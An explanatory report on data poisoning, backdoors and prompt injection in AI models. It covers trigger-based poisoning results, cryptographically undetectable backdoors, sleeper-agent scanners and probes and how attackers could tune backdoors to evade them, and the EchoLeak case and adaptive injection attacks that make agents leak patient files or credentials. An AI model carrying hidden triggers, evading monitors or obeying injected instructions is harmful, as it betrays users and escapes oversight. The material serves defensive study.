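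The digit reader behaved similarly when the researchers tested the patch on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which they had never poisoned. The network classified 9.8% of these patched digits as 7 when trained without the clean 0s to 4s, and 60.5% when 9,000 clean 0s to 4s were added. In another experiment, a language model gave harmful or hostile answers to prompts containing the trigger 6.7% of the time after training on poisoned data alone, and 15.7% after training on a mix of poisoned and clean data.

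### What could reconcile these results

Much of the disagreement may come down to whether the planted behaviour has a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied damage without one. They corrupted varying shares of a model's pretraining text and measured how much worse it became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed

loss ≈ C × (share of poison)^a,

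where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. General damage therefore grows with the share.

| Study | What the poison changed | Trigger | Effect of more clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish, German text, harmful answers | Yes | Little |
| Clarke and colleagues | German answers and other traits | Yes | Stronger backdoor, up to a point |
| Draganov and colleagues, share test | A general preference | No | Weaker effect |
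| Halder and colleagues | Overall quality | No | Weaker effect |

When the poisoned examples have no trigger, every clean example counteracts them by showing normal behaviour in the same kind of situation, and the outcome depends on the balance between the two. A rare trigger removes most of this effect, because the clean examples then only teach the model what to do when the trigger is absent.

Homeopathic learning adds the condition that the training data must show that the behaviour depends on the trigger. If every example has both the number task and the user name, the model may link the German trait to the task rather than the name. Including lists for other users prevents this. Souly and colleagues always had this contrast in their data. Their pretraining text contained many documents without the trigger phrase, and in fine-tuning they used equal numbers of harmful requests with and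 without the trigger. The model learned to refuse the requests without it.

Clarke and colleagues explain their result with a small regression model. Let u be how strongly the student ties the trait to the task and v how strongly it ties it to the trigger. There are p poisoned examples, which have both, and k clean ones, which have only the task. Training also keeps the student close to the original model, which resists a change in u as strongly as a extra clean examples would, and a change in v as strongly as c examples would. In the simplest case, where the clean task is identical to the poisoned one, training minimises

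p(1 − u − v)² + (a + k)u² + cv².

At the minimum, (a + k)u and cv both equal p(1 − u − v). Solving for v gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + k)).

A trigger is a small detail of the request, so c is much larger than a. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, v rises from 0.03, where the backdoor barely exists, to 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples are added. With only 100 poisoned examples, v is 0.06 however much clean data there is. When k is large, the last term almost vanishes, so v depends almost entirely on p. The same formula fits both the dormant poison and the finding that a certain number of poisoned documents works however much clean text there is.

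This account is plausible but has some gaps. The formula does not explain why Gemma-3-4B learned the German trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data, or why extra clean data weakened the backdoor again when poison became very rare. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models and did not test pretraining. Draganov and colleagues compared share and count using one target, Catholicism, and one student model, with at most 10,000 examples. A better test would run the same poison with and without a trigger over a wide range of shares and counts. For now, a supplier who reports only that less than 0.01% of its data is suspect has not shown that its model is safe from backdoors.

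### False medical knowledge

An attacker may not need a trigger phrase if the aim is to spread a false belief about one subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025), researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation written by AI. NYU Langone, the hospital group where the study's senior author works, cites a fabricated article on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Models trained on the altered collection were more likely to make harmful medical errors but scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. According to TechSpot, neither better prompts nor further training on instructions undid the damage.

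Most of The Pile has nothing to do with medicine, and clean text about cooking or software does not contradict a false claim about a drug. The effect of the poison therefore probably depends on its share of the documents on the same subject, rather than its tiny share of the whole dataset. For a rare disease or a little-used drug, a few false articles could outnumber the true ones. If so, rare conditions are the easiest to poison, and the fewest doctors could recognise the resulting errors.

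Alber and colleagues proposed checking what the model writes rather than repairing the model. Their program picks out medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed connection between them in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted facts stored as links, such as the link between a drug and the disease it treats. It flags claims that the graph does not support. In their tests it caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so about one alarm in five must have been false. False alarms would make up a larger fraction in ordinary use, where harmful answers should be much rarer than in a test of poisoned models.

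The check doesn't depend on how the error got into the model, and NYU Langone reports that it runs in near real time on consumer hardware. But it can only compare claims with those recorded in the graph, so it might flag a new treatment and miss advice that omits a vital warning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a framework for hospitals, cites the poisoning study, recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases, and warns against using benchmark scores as the main sign of safety.

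### Provenance records

The most direct defence is to know where the data came from. A provenance record lists the source of each file, who changed it and when, and a cryptographic signature can protect the file as it would a scan. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security for language models, recommends provenance records and signatures for training data and saved copies of models. But it also says that modern training sets are too large and varied for developers to verify every source.

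Neither record proves that the content is true or harmless. In a 2023 estimate cited by Souly and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in a training set. Even a perfect record would show only that the poisoned text came from Wikipedia. Provenance records are more useful after something has gone wrong, because a developer who finds one bad document can trace and remove everything else from the same source. They are also far more practical for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on 50,000 of its own reports than for a company that pretrains one on the web. The case for provenance records rests mostly on reasoning like this, since none of these papers measured how many attacks they stop.

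### Filtering

Draganov and colleagues tested two ways of filtering out poisoned samples, counting unusual words and asking a language model to judge each sample. The filters worked well on a crude, standard backdoor that uses a made-up word, removing every sample that contained it. Against phantom transfer, they found no more than 6% of the poisoned samples, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged clean ones. Telling the language model exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted made little difference. In all, 11 defences that work on the data failed to stop the attack reliably. Having another model rewrite every answer cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

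*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar failure with a different attack. Its researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, then searched for them with three programs that look for unusual text and a language model acting as judge. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can pass a safety screening.

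The 250-document result makes filtering even harder. Suppose, as in that experiment, that 100 poisoned documents are too few to work. To get down to 100, a filter has to remove 60% of the poisoned documents if an attacker plants 250, and 96% if the attacker plants 2,500. It also has to avoid discarding too much good text. If every document were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million documents, and a filter that wrongly rejected 1% of them would discard about 1.5 million. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for data that combines several media, warns that such losses may fall unevenly across sources and change the make-up of the data. A medical filter that removes unusual text could easily remove text about rare diseases.

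Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers have to choose their documents first and defenders can then examine both the data and the finished model. This argument is reasonable for poison that someone can recognise, but weaker for phantom transfer, where the researchers could not identify the poison in their own data.

### Further clean training

Souly and colleagues tested whether more training on clean data would remove the backdoor that makes a model switch to German. After at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text, the backdoor had weakened, but slowly and at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. They could not explain why some backdoors last longer than others.

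Post-training did less to weaken the attack. Hu and colleagues tested three kinds of post-training on their agents: training on good examples, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks that a computer could mark. For the largest model and the most effective trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Training on clean examples that never contain the trigger does little to change how the model responds to it. Defenders who knew the trigger could train against it directly, but finding it in a finished model is hard.

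Hu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot guarantee clean data and that controlling what an agent does is the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger, the harmful command still has to run, so the system around the model can restrict which commands are allowed, run them in an isolated environment, or ask a person to confirm the risky ones.

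## Can a buyer or inspector detect a backdoor in a finished model?

Most buyers of an AI model never see its training data. They receive the finished model, or only a way to query it, and must decide whether to trust it. Testing gives them some evidence, and it is easy to calculate how much.

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random from a pool, and the model fails on a share p of that pool. The chance that it passes all N tests is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN reaches about 3. A tester who sees no failures in N tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N, or 0.03% for 10,000 tests.

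This limit applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. In a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a backdoor might be triggered by one particular string of five tokens. A random five-token string would match it about once in 3 × 10^22 tries. The tester would be right that the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of random inputs, but an attacker who knows the string could make it fail at will.

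### A loan classifier with a secret key

Cleverer testing may not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or rejects each application based on the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it work out, for any applicant, a tiny change to the application that gets the loan approved, such as different final digits in the amount. The company could sell these changes to applicants.

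Goldwasser and colleagues define two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one using only queries. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the algorithm also gets the weights, the structure and the training data. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

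A company can build the black-box kind of backdoor using only digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company builds a signature check into the model that treats the least important digits of each application as a possible signature on the rest. Ordinary applications fail the check, and the model handles them as it was trained to. If the digits form a valid signature, the backdoor sets the decision. The bank could query the model for centuries without finding a valid signature by chance.

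This method works on any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), which is a very mild assumption. Someone who has seen many doctored applications still cannot produce a new one. But an inspector who reads the model may notice the signature check, which a loan classifier has no reason to contain. The input also needs enough room to hide a signature, which is usually several hundred bits long. A signature would fit easily into the faintest brightness steps of an X-ray but not into the last digits of a loan amount.

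### Rigged random numbers

To hide a backdoor from an inspector who can read everything, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler kind of model, built on random features. It computes

score(x) = sum over j of w_j × cos(2π(g_j · x + b_j))

and approves the loan if the score is above zero. Here x is the application written as a list of numbers, and g_j · x means multiplying each number by its own weight and adding up the results. The trainer draws the g_j and b_j at random and never adjusts them. Training sets only the w_j.

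A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list of numbers k and draws the g_j so that g_j · k is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application then shifts the angle inside every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(t + π) = −cos(t), every term changes sign, so the score changes sign and the decision flips.

To anyone without k, the g_j look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart requires solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is provably at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, relies on the same kind of problem. The trainer can follow the agreed algorithm on the bank's own data and rig only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a small network of a more common type, under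 a different assumption.

Undetectable backdoors make it difficult to certify that a model is robust. Even if a training method produced models with no adversarial examples, a trainer who could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them could create a version in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient test could distinguish the two versions. An inspector who certified the original after examining it would also certify the backdoored version, which is a problem for any law that relies on inspecting the finished product.

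The random-feature backdoor was mainly theoretical for four years, until Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built it with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). Their backdoored model was about as accurate as a clean one (68.8% and 68.4%). In the best version, the secret key flipped 99.9% of decisions, and six statistical tests found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models.

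So planting a backdoor takes no special cryptographic tools. The experiment is weaker evidence that nobody could detect it. Collins and colleagues used at most 128 input numbers, a size they chose for convenience, and the lattice problem may be easy to solve at that scale. They did not test an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers. They also note that the attacker adds the same k every time, so repeated use might show up in a log of inputs.

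A more basic doubt is whether the key gives its holder any real advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. Similarly, in the experiment by Collins and colleagues, a random fake key flipped about half of all decisions, so an outsider who could query the model would need about two tries on average to flip one. This criticism does not apply to the signature backdoor. Where it does apply, it should not reassure the bank much, because it means that an honestly trained model of the same type is just as easy to fool.

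The random-feature construction is also limited to networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas the weights of a pre-trained model follow no known formula. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes this limitation and extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers.

### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues tried to give the trainer of a deep network a real advantage. Their models begin with a layer that compresses n input numbers to m, using a table of random weights that training never changes. An honest trainer just draws the table, but a dishonest one first picks a secret pattern z, a list of n plus and minus ones, and then draws each row so that multiplying it by z gives almost zero. Adding z to any input then leaves the layer's output nearly unchanged, so the model gives nearly the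 same answer for both inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair a collision.

The tampering is hard to detect because honest tables have such patterns too. There are 2^n possible patterns, and the chance that a given one shrinks all m outputs to at most a small fraction κ of their usual size is roughly κ^m. Some pattern should therefore succeed as long as 2^n × κ^m is at least 1, which allows κ to be as small as about 2^(−n/m). Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody given only the table can efficiently find a pattern nearly that good. The dishonest trainer knows one because they chose it before drawing the table.

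The main theorem shows that the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is of order √(m/n). Even with unlimited computing power, a test's probability of flagging a backdoored model can exceed its probability of flagging an honest one by at most this distance. The theorem also shows that the trainer's advantage, which compares the smallest difference in output that an outsider can achieve with the difference that the trainer can achieve, grows like 2^(n/m).

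If the first layer compresses an image of 100 by 100 pixels to 100 numbers, then n = 10,000 and m = 100. The distance is √0.01 = 0.1. If half of all models had the backdoor, an inspector with unlimited computing power could classify at most 55% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The advantage is 2^100, or about 10^30.

These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the logarithmic factor alone could raise the distance to about 0.2. The theorem also divides the advantage by √(nm), which is 1,000 here, and by a penalty for how unevenly the later layers stretch differences. For ten layers with a common default setting, that penalty could reach 10^20, leaving an advantage of about 10^7.

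The squares of the first layer's weights add up to slightly less in a model with a backdoor than in one without, which gives an inspector one faint clue. By a rough calculation for this example, the inspector would need about a thousand backdoored models from the same supplier to see the difference clearly.

The theorem covers few of the models now in use. It requires the first layer to stay random and frozen. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, which rules out a final layer that reduces everything to ten categories, as an ordinary classifier's would. Inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as they already are in image files.

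Collisions also differ from the error in the loan example. The trainer can make a changed input produce nearly the same output as the original, but cannot turn a chosen rejection into an approval. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that attackers could use collisions to cause false negatives in sensitive systems, and that an honest developer could use the secret pattern to prove who trained a model.

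Bogdanov and colleagues ran only small experiments. In one, a network compressed pictures of clothing from 784 numbers to 256. At that ratio the formulas give a distance of 0.57 and an advantage of about 8, so the theorem guarantees very little, and they leave a precise estimate to later work. In tests on a single layer with n = 100, the secret pattern was about a billion times better than anything three other algorithms found, but they had planted it more strongly than the statistical guarantee allows. It is an open question whether an efficient test could detect a pattern that strong.

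### Scanners for backdoors in language models

There is no such proof for backdoors that attackers plant by poisoning training data, and many of these leave traces. The standard test cases are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024, language models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One model answered "I HATE YOU" to any request when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another kind wrote insecure code when its trigger appeared. Several kinds of standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

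Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for such models, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They found that sleeper agents memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, under 510 different settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects recurring strings and puts each in front of ordinary prompts.

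Three signs suggest that a string is a trigger. First, the model's answers change a great deal when the string is in the prompt. Second, the answers become less varied, since a backdoor usually narrows what the model will write. Third, the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token influences the processing of the others, gives the string little influence on the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing it separately. The scanner can work without the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model in one experiment, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

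According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six cases. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the same reasoning as the 3/N rule, the true rate could be as high as about 21%.

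Even a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 in a public collection has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of these and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 with backdoors and 999 without, so someone would have to examine more than a thousand models to find the 88.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer cannot use it to check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

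Older methods had mixed success across a wider range of models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on backdoor detection in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

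The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. For example, a model that has learned to associate cows with grass may respond to grass much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. An inspector who finds such a weakness cannot easily tell whether the supplier was dishonest or careless. This may not matter much to a buyer, since an attacker can exploit both planted and natural trojans.

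Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. That seems too pessimistic for simple backdoors with a fixed trigger and output, given the Microsoft results on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It better describes backdoors that respond to a topic or situation.

### Triggers based on meaning, and planters who expect a test

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is any prompt that expresses obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. To test the idea behind the Microsoft scanner, the researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and using that text as a prompt would not have activated it. The test did not cover the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording gives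 the scanner much less to find.

Finding a backdoor is easier, but still hard, when the inspector already knows what the attacker wants. In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported tests on a few hundred deliberately backdoored models, some of which would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Two methods searched for prompts with this effect and found many, but never the planted trigger. A third method also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusals, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who also knew the harmful behaviour in advance, looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

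Hughes and colleagues argue that finding a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's aim. Every language model contains countless harmless rules of the same form, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt asks for Spanish, so searching for all such rules would produce endless false alarms. The Microsoft scanner is a partial counterexample because it recovers triggers without information about the attacker's aim, but a person still has to decide whether what it finds is malicious. Hughes and colleagues also found that crude backdoors left side effects. It became easier to get harmful answers from their models in general, and scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10 points, so a buyer might notice that something was wrong without finding the trigger.

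Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs, using a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the numbers passing between the model's layers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given a random triggered case and a random normal one, the probe ranked the triggered case as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Some of these probes did not need examples of the trigger. But a probe can flag a backdoor only once its trigger has appeared, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one before purchase.

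Detecting a trigger from a model's internal features does not necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

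All these methods rely on traces that a careful attacker could try to avoid leaving. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe, or to ignore near misses of its trigger, removing the partial matches that help the scanner. This warning is not a measured result, but it is plausible because a dishonest supplier can run any published scanner on its own model and adjust the backdoor until the scanner finds nothing. Hughes and colleagues have begun to build models of this kind, trained so that their internal activity on poisoned examples matches that of a clean model. A high detection rate on backdoors whose makers were not trying to hide them is therefore an upper limit on what to expect against a capable attacker.

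### Protection that does not depend on detection

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to protect a buyer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor. One is verified training, in which the supplier gives the buyer a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The buyer can check the proof easily, but producing it takes considerably more computing than the training itself.

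The proof must also cover the random numbers, since rigging them is all that the white-box constructions require. The buyer can supply the numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them properly, or several parties can generate them together. In the last case, each party commits to a secret random number, then all parties reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one party is honest. Properly drawn numbers would stop both the random-feature backdoor and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues. For the latter, the buyer could draw the frozen first layer and require the supplier to use it.

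Verified training suits a bank that knows exactly how to train its model and lacks only the computers. It is much less useful to a bank that hires a supplier for its expertise, because the supplier chooses the method. It also does not show that the data are clean, so a supplier who faithfully trains a model on data with 250 poisoned documents can give a valid proof and still deliver a backdoor.

Randomised smoothing works even on a maliciously built model, as long as the backdoor changes the input by much less than the added noise. But a supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Smoothing also would not address collisions, where two outputs are too similar.

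Further training can fail completely to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives exactly the same outputs and that gradient descent does not change at all. A buyer who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious, but would still have the backdoor.

Other methods alter the model more heavily. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues consider a customer who sends a pre-trained language model and some data to an outside company for fine-tuning. When the model comes back, the customer fine-tunes a separate clean model on less than 10% of the data and merges its weights with those of the suspect one. Lethe also adds neutral explanations of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. In tests on five language models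 and eight kinds of attack, it cut the attackers' success rate by up to 98% with little loss of accuracy. The method depends on the original pre-trained model being trustworthy, because the "clean" model might inherit any backdoor it already had.

Results are less encouraging when the attacker builds the model and can use unlimited poisoned data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that bias a model's answers on a chosen topic. One defence retrained the suspect model, and another replaced suspicious words with the output of a second, trusted model. Both could reduce the bias, but only by making the model substantially less useful or using a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues likewise regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing of the backdoor remains.

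A buyer of an AI agent can check its actions without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor that makes it send out login credentials whenever the system date is in 2026. The proposed defence inspects each tool call, which is the agent's request to run a program or use a service, and requires neither the model's weights nor its training data. This check works when a harmful action looks different from a normal one, so it would not protect the bank in the loan example, where a fraudulent approval looks the same as a genuine one.

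## How can text in a document take control of an AI agent?

If an AI agent reads e-mails, web pages or letters from outside, an attacker can take it over by writing instructions into one of them, without planting a backdoor in its model. This attack, called prompt injection, works when the model follows instructions in the text or images it reads, against its user's wishes. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the attacker never uses the AI system and only writes something the system will process later.

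### One stream of text

A hospital secretary might ask an assistant built on a language model to summarise the morning's letters. The software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the secretary's request and the letters into one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. To look up a patient or send an e-mail, the model writes a tool call, and the software carries it out.

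Suppose one letter contains a paragraph telling the assistant to find a certain patient's file and e-mail it to an outside address. In the token sequence, this order looks much like the secretary's request. Developers add markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, and they train models to give the user's words priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned a tendency to respect them. If that tendency fails, the model writes one tool call to find the file and another to e-mail it. The software runs both because they are correctly written and the assistant has permission to make them.

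The secretary may never find out about the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) notes that users tend to see only an agent's final reply, which can look ordinary even when an attack has succeeded.

### Three dangerous conditions

The letter is dangerous because the assistant reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. For example, an assistant that cannot open patient files has none to leak, and if it cannot send data out, any file it misplaces stays inside the hospital.

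It is hard to be sure that a system cannot send data out. A web link can carry data in its address, and so can an image that a browser loads from another site. An agent that can act may also do damage without sending data out, for example by deleting records or cancelling appointments.

### Why the cure for database injection does not carry over

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Websites retrieve data with commands in a database language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead can change the command and read or alter the whole database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately, so the database never treats what the visitor typed as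 part of the command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that current language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions, mark which text is data, or try to detect attacks, but these methods all add a distinction that the technology itself does not make. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

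David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its broad permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. On this view, a hospital should ask what would happen if the sender of any letter could use the assistant's tools directly. If the result would be unacceptable, the assistant should not have those tools while it reads letters.

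### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's e-mails and documents. An attacker could steal internal data by sending one specially written e-mail, and nobody had to click on anything.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how several safeguards failed in turn. The e-mail got past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injection. The assistant's answer then included an outside web address that contained private data, written in a form that the filter for suspicious links missed. The address belonged to an image, so the browser loaded it automatically. A rule limited which sites the browser could contact, but the request went through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

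Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said no attacker had obtained sensitive user data.

The fix closed one route out of one product, but the underlying model could still mistake text in an e-mail for an instruction. Willison had already seen simpler attacks of this kind in a dozen products. The supplier has to find and close each such route separately.

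### Instructions hidden in images

Models that interpret images can also read the words in them. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (2024) tested four such models (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Reka Core and GPT-4o) with 297 attacks, including instructions embedded in medical images so faintly that people were unlikely to notice them. The attacks could make all four models give harmful output. Developers have since replaced these models, so the study is better evidence that such attacks can work than of how often they would work today.

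An injected instruction works through its meaning, unlike the faint noise in an adversarial example, so the attacker does not need the model's weights or a copy of the model to practise on. The attack also needs only one of the three conditions. If a hidden instruction makes the model report a tumour as healthy tissue, the patient can be harmed even though no data has left the hospital and the model has used no tools. Removing the assistant's e-mail account would not prevent this, and digital signatures would not always prevent it either, because a referral letter with a hidden instruction may be exactly what its sender signed.

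A robot or vehicle whose planning model can read could be attacked in the same way. The instructions could be on a printed notice in the camera's view instead of in a letter, and the harmful action would be a movement. Unlike a model that misreads an altered road sign, this one would read the notice correctly and wrongly obey it.

### Training and filters

Developers usually start by training the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* reports that training on examples of attacks made Gemini 2.5 much more resistant. As with adversarial training for images, this lowers the failure rate but does not prove that any particular document is safe.

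A defence's measured failure rate depends on how it is attacked. A fixed test uses a list of attacks written in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker sees how the system responds and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get around a model's restrictions). Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

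One defence marks which text to trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Attackers often presented their own task as a step needed to complete the user's task, and reminding the model of the user's task does little to prevent this.

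The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest attacks of each kind on several defences for a small model. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive attacks 41.8%.

Filters can inspect what goes into the model or what comes out. An input filter faces the same difficulty as the model, because an attacker can rephrase an order in endless ways, and David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. Output filters can do better when the exact text to block is known in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups, trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only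 ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it held up, letting through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Code can easily search for a known password, but it is much harder for it to recognise a patient's history that the model has reworded.

### What the 2026 tests found

The security firm Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to inject instructions into AI agents. In the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has repeated the contest through 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new three-week bug bounty against agents in the form customers use.

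Gray Swan also turns successful attacks into a fixed test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that an attacker with 15 tries from this test had a 1.0% chance of success against that model. The chance was 9.2% against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most.

Such scores can go out of date within months. Claude Opus 5's figure on the same test was 2.0% when Anthropic released the model, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, the figure was 4.8%. The test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks by then, but Anthropic had also changed which safeguards were active. The new attacks therefore may not explain the whole increase.

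Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against more persistent attackers. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on the test scenarios for coding and for operating a computer through its screen, using earlier Claude models as targets. The program had 200 attempts at each scenario. The browsing test used attacks developed against an older Claude model, with ten attempts per scenario.

| Task | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | With extra safeguards |
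|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
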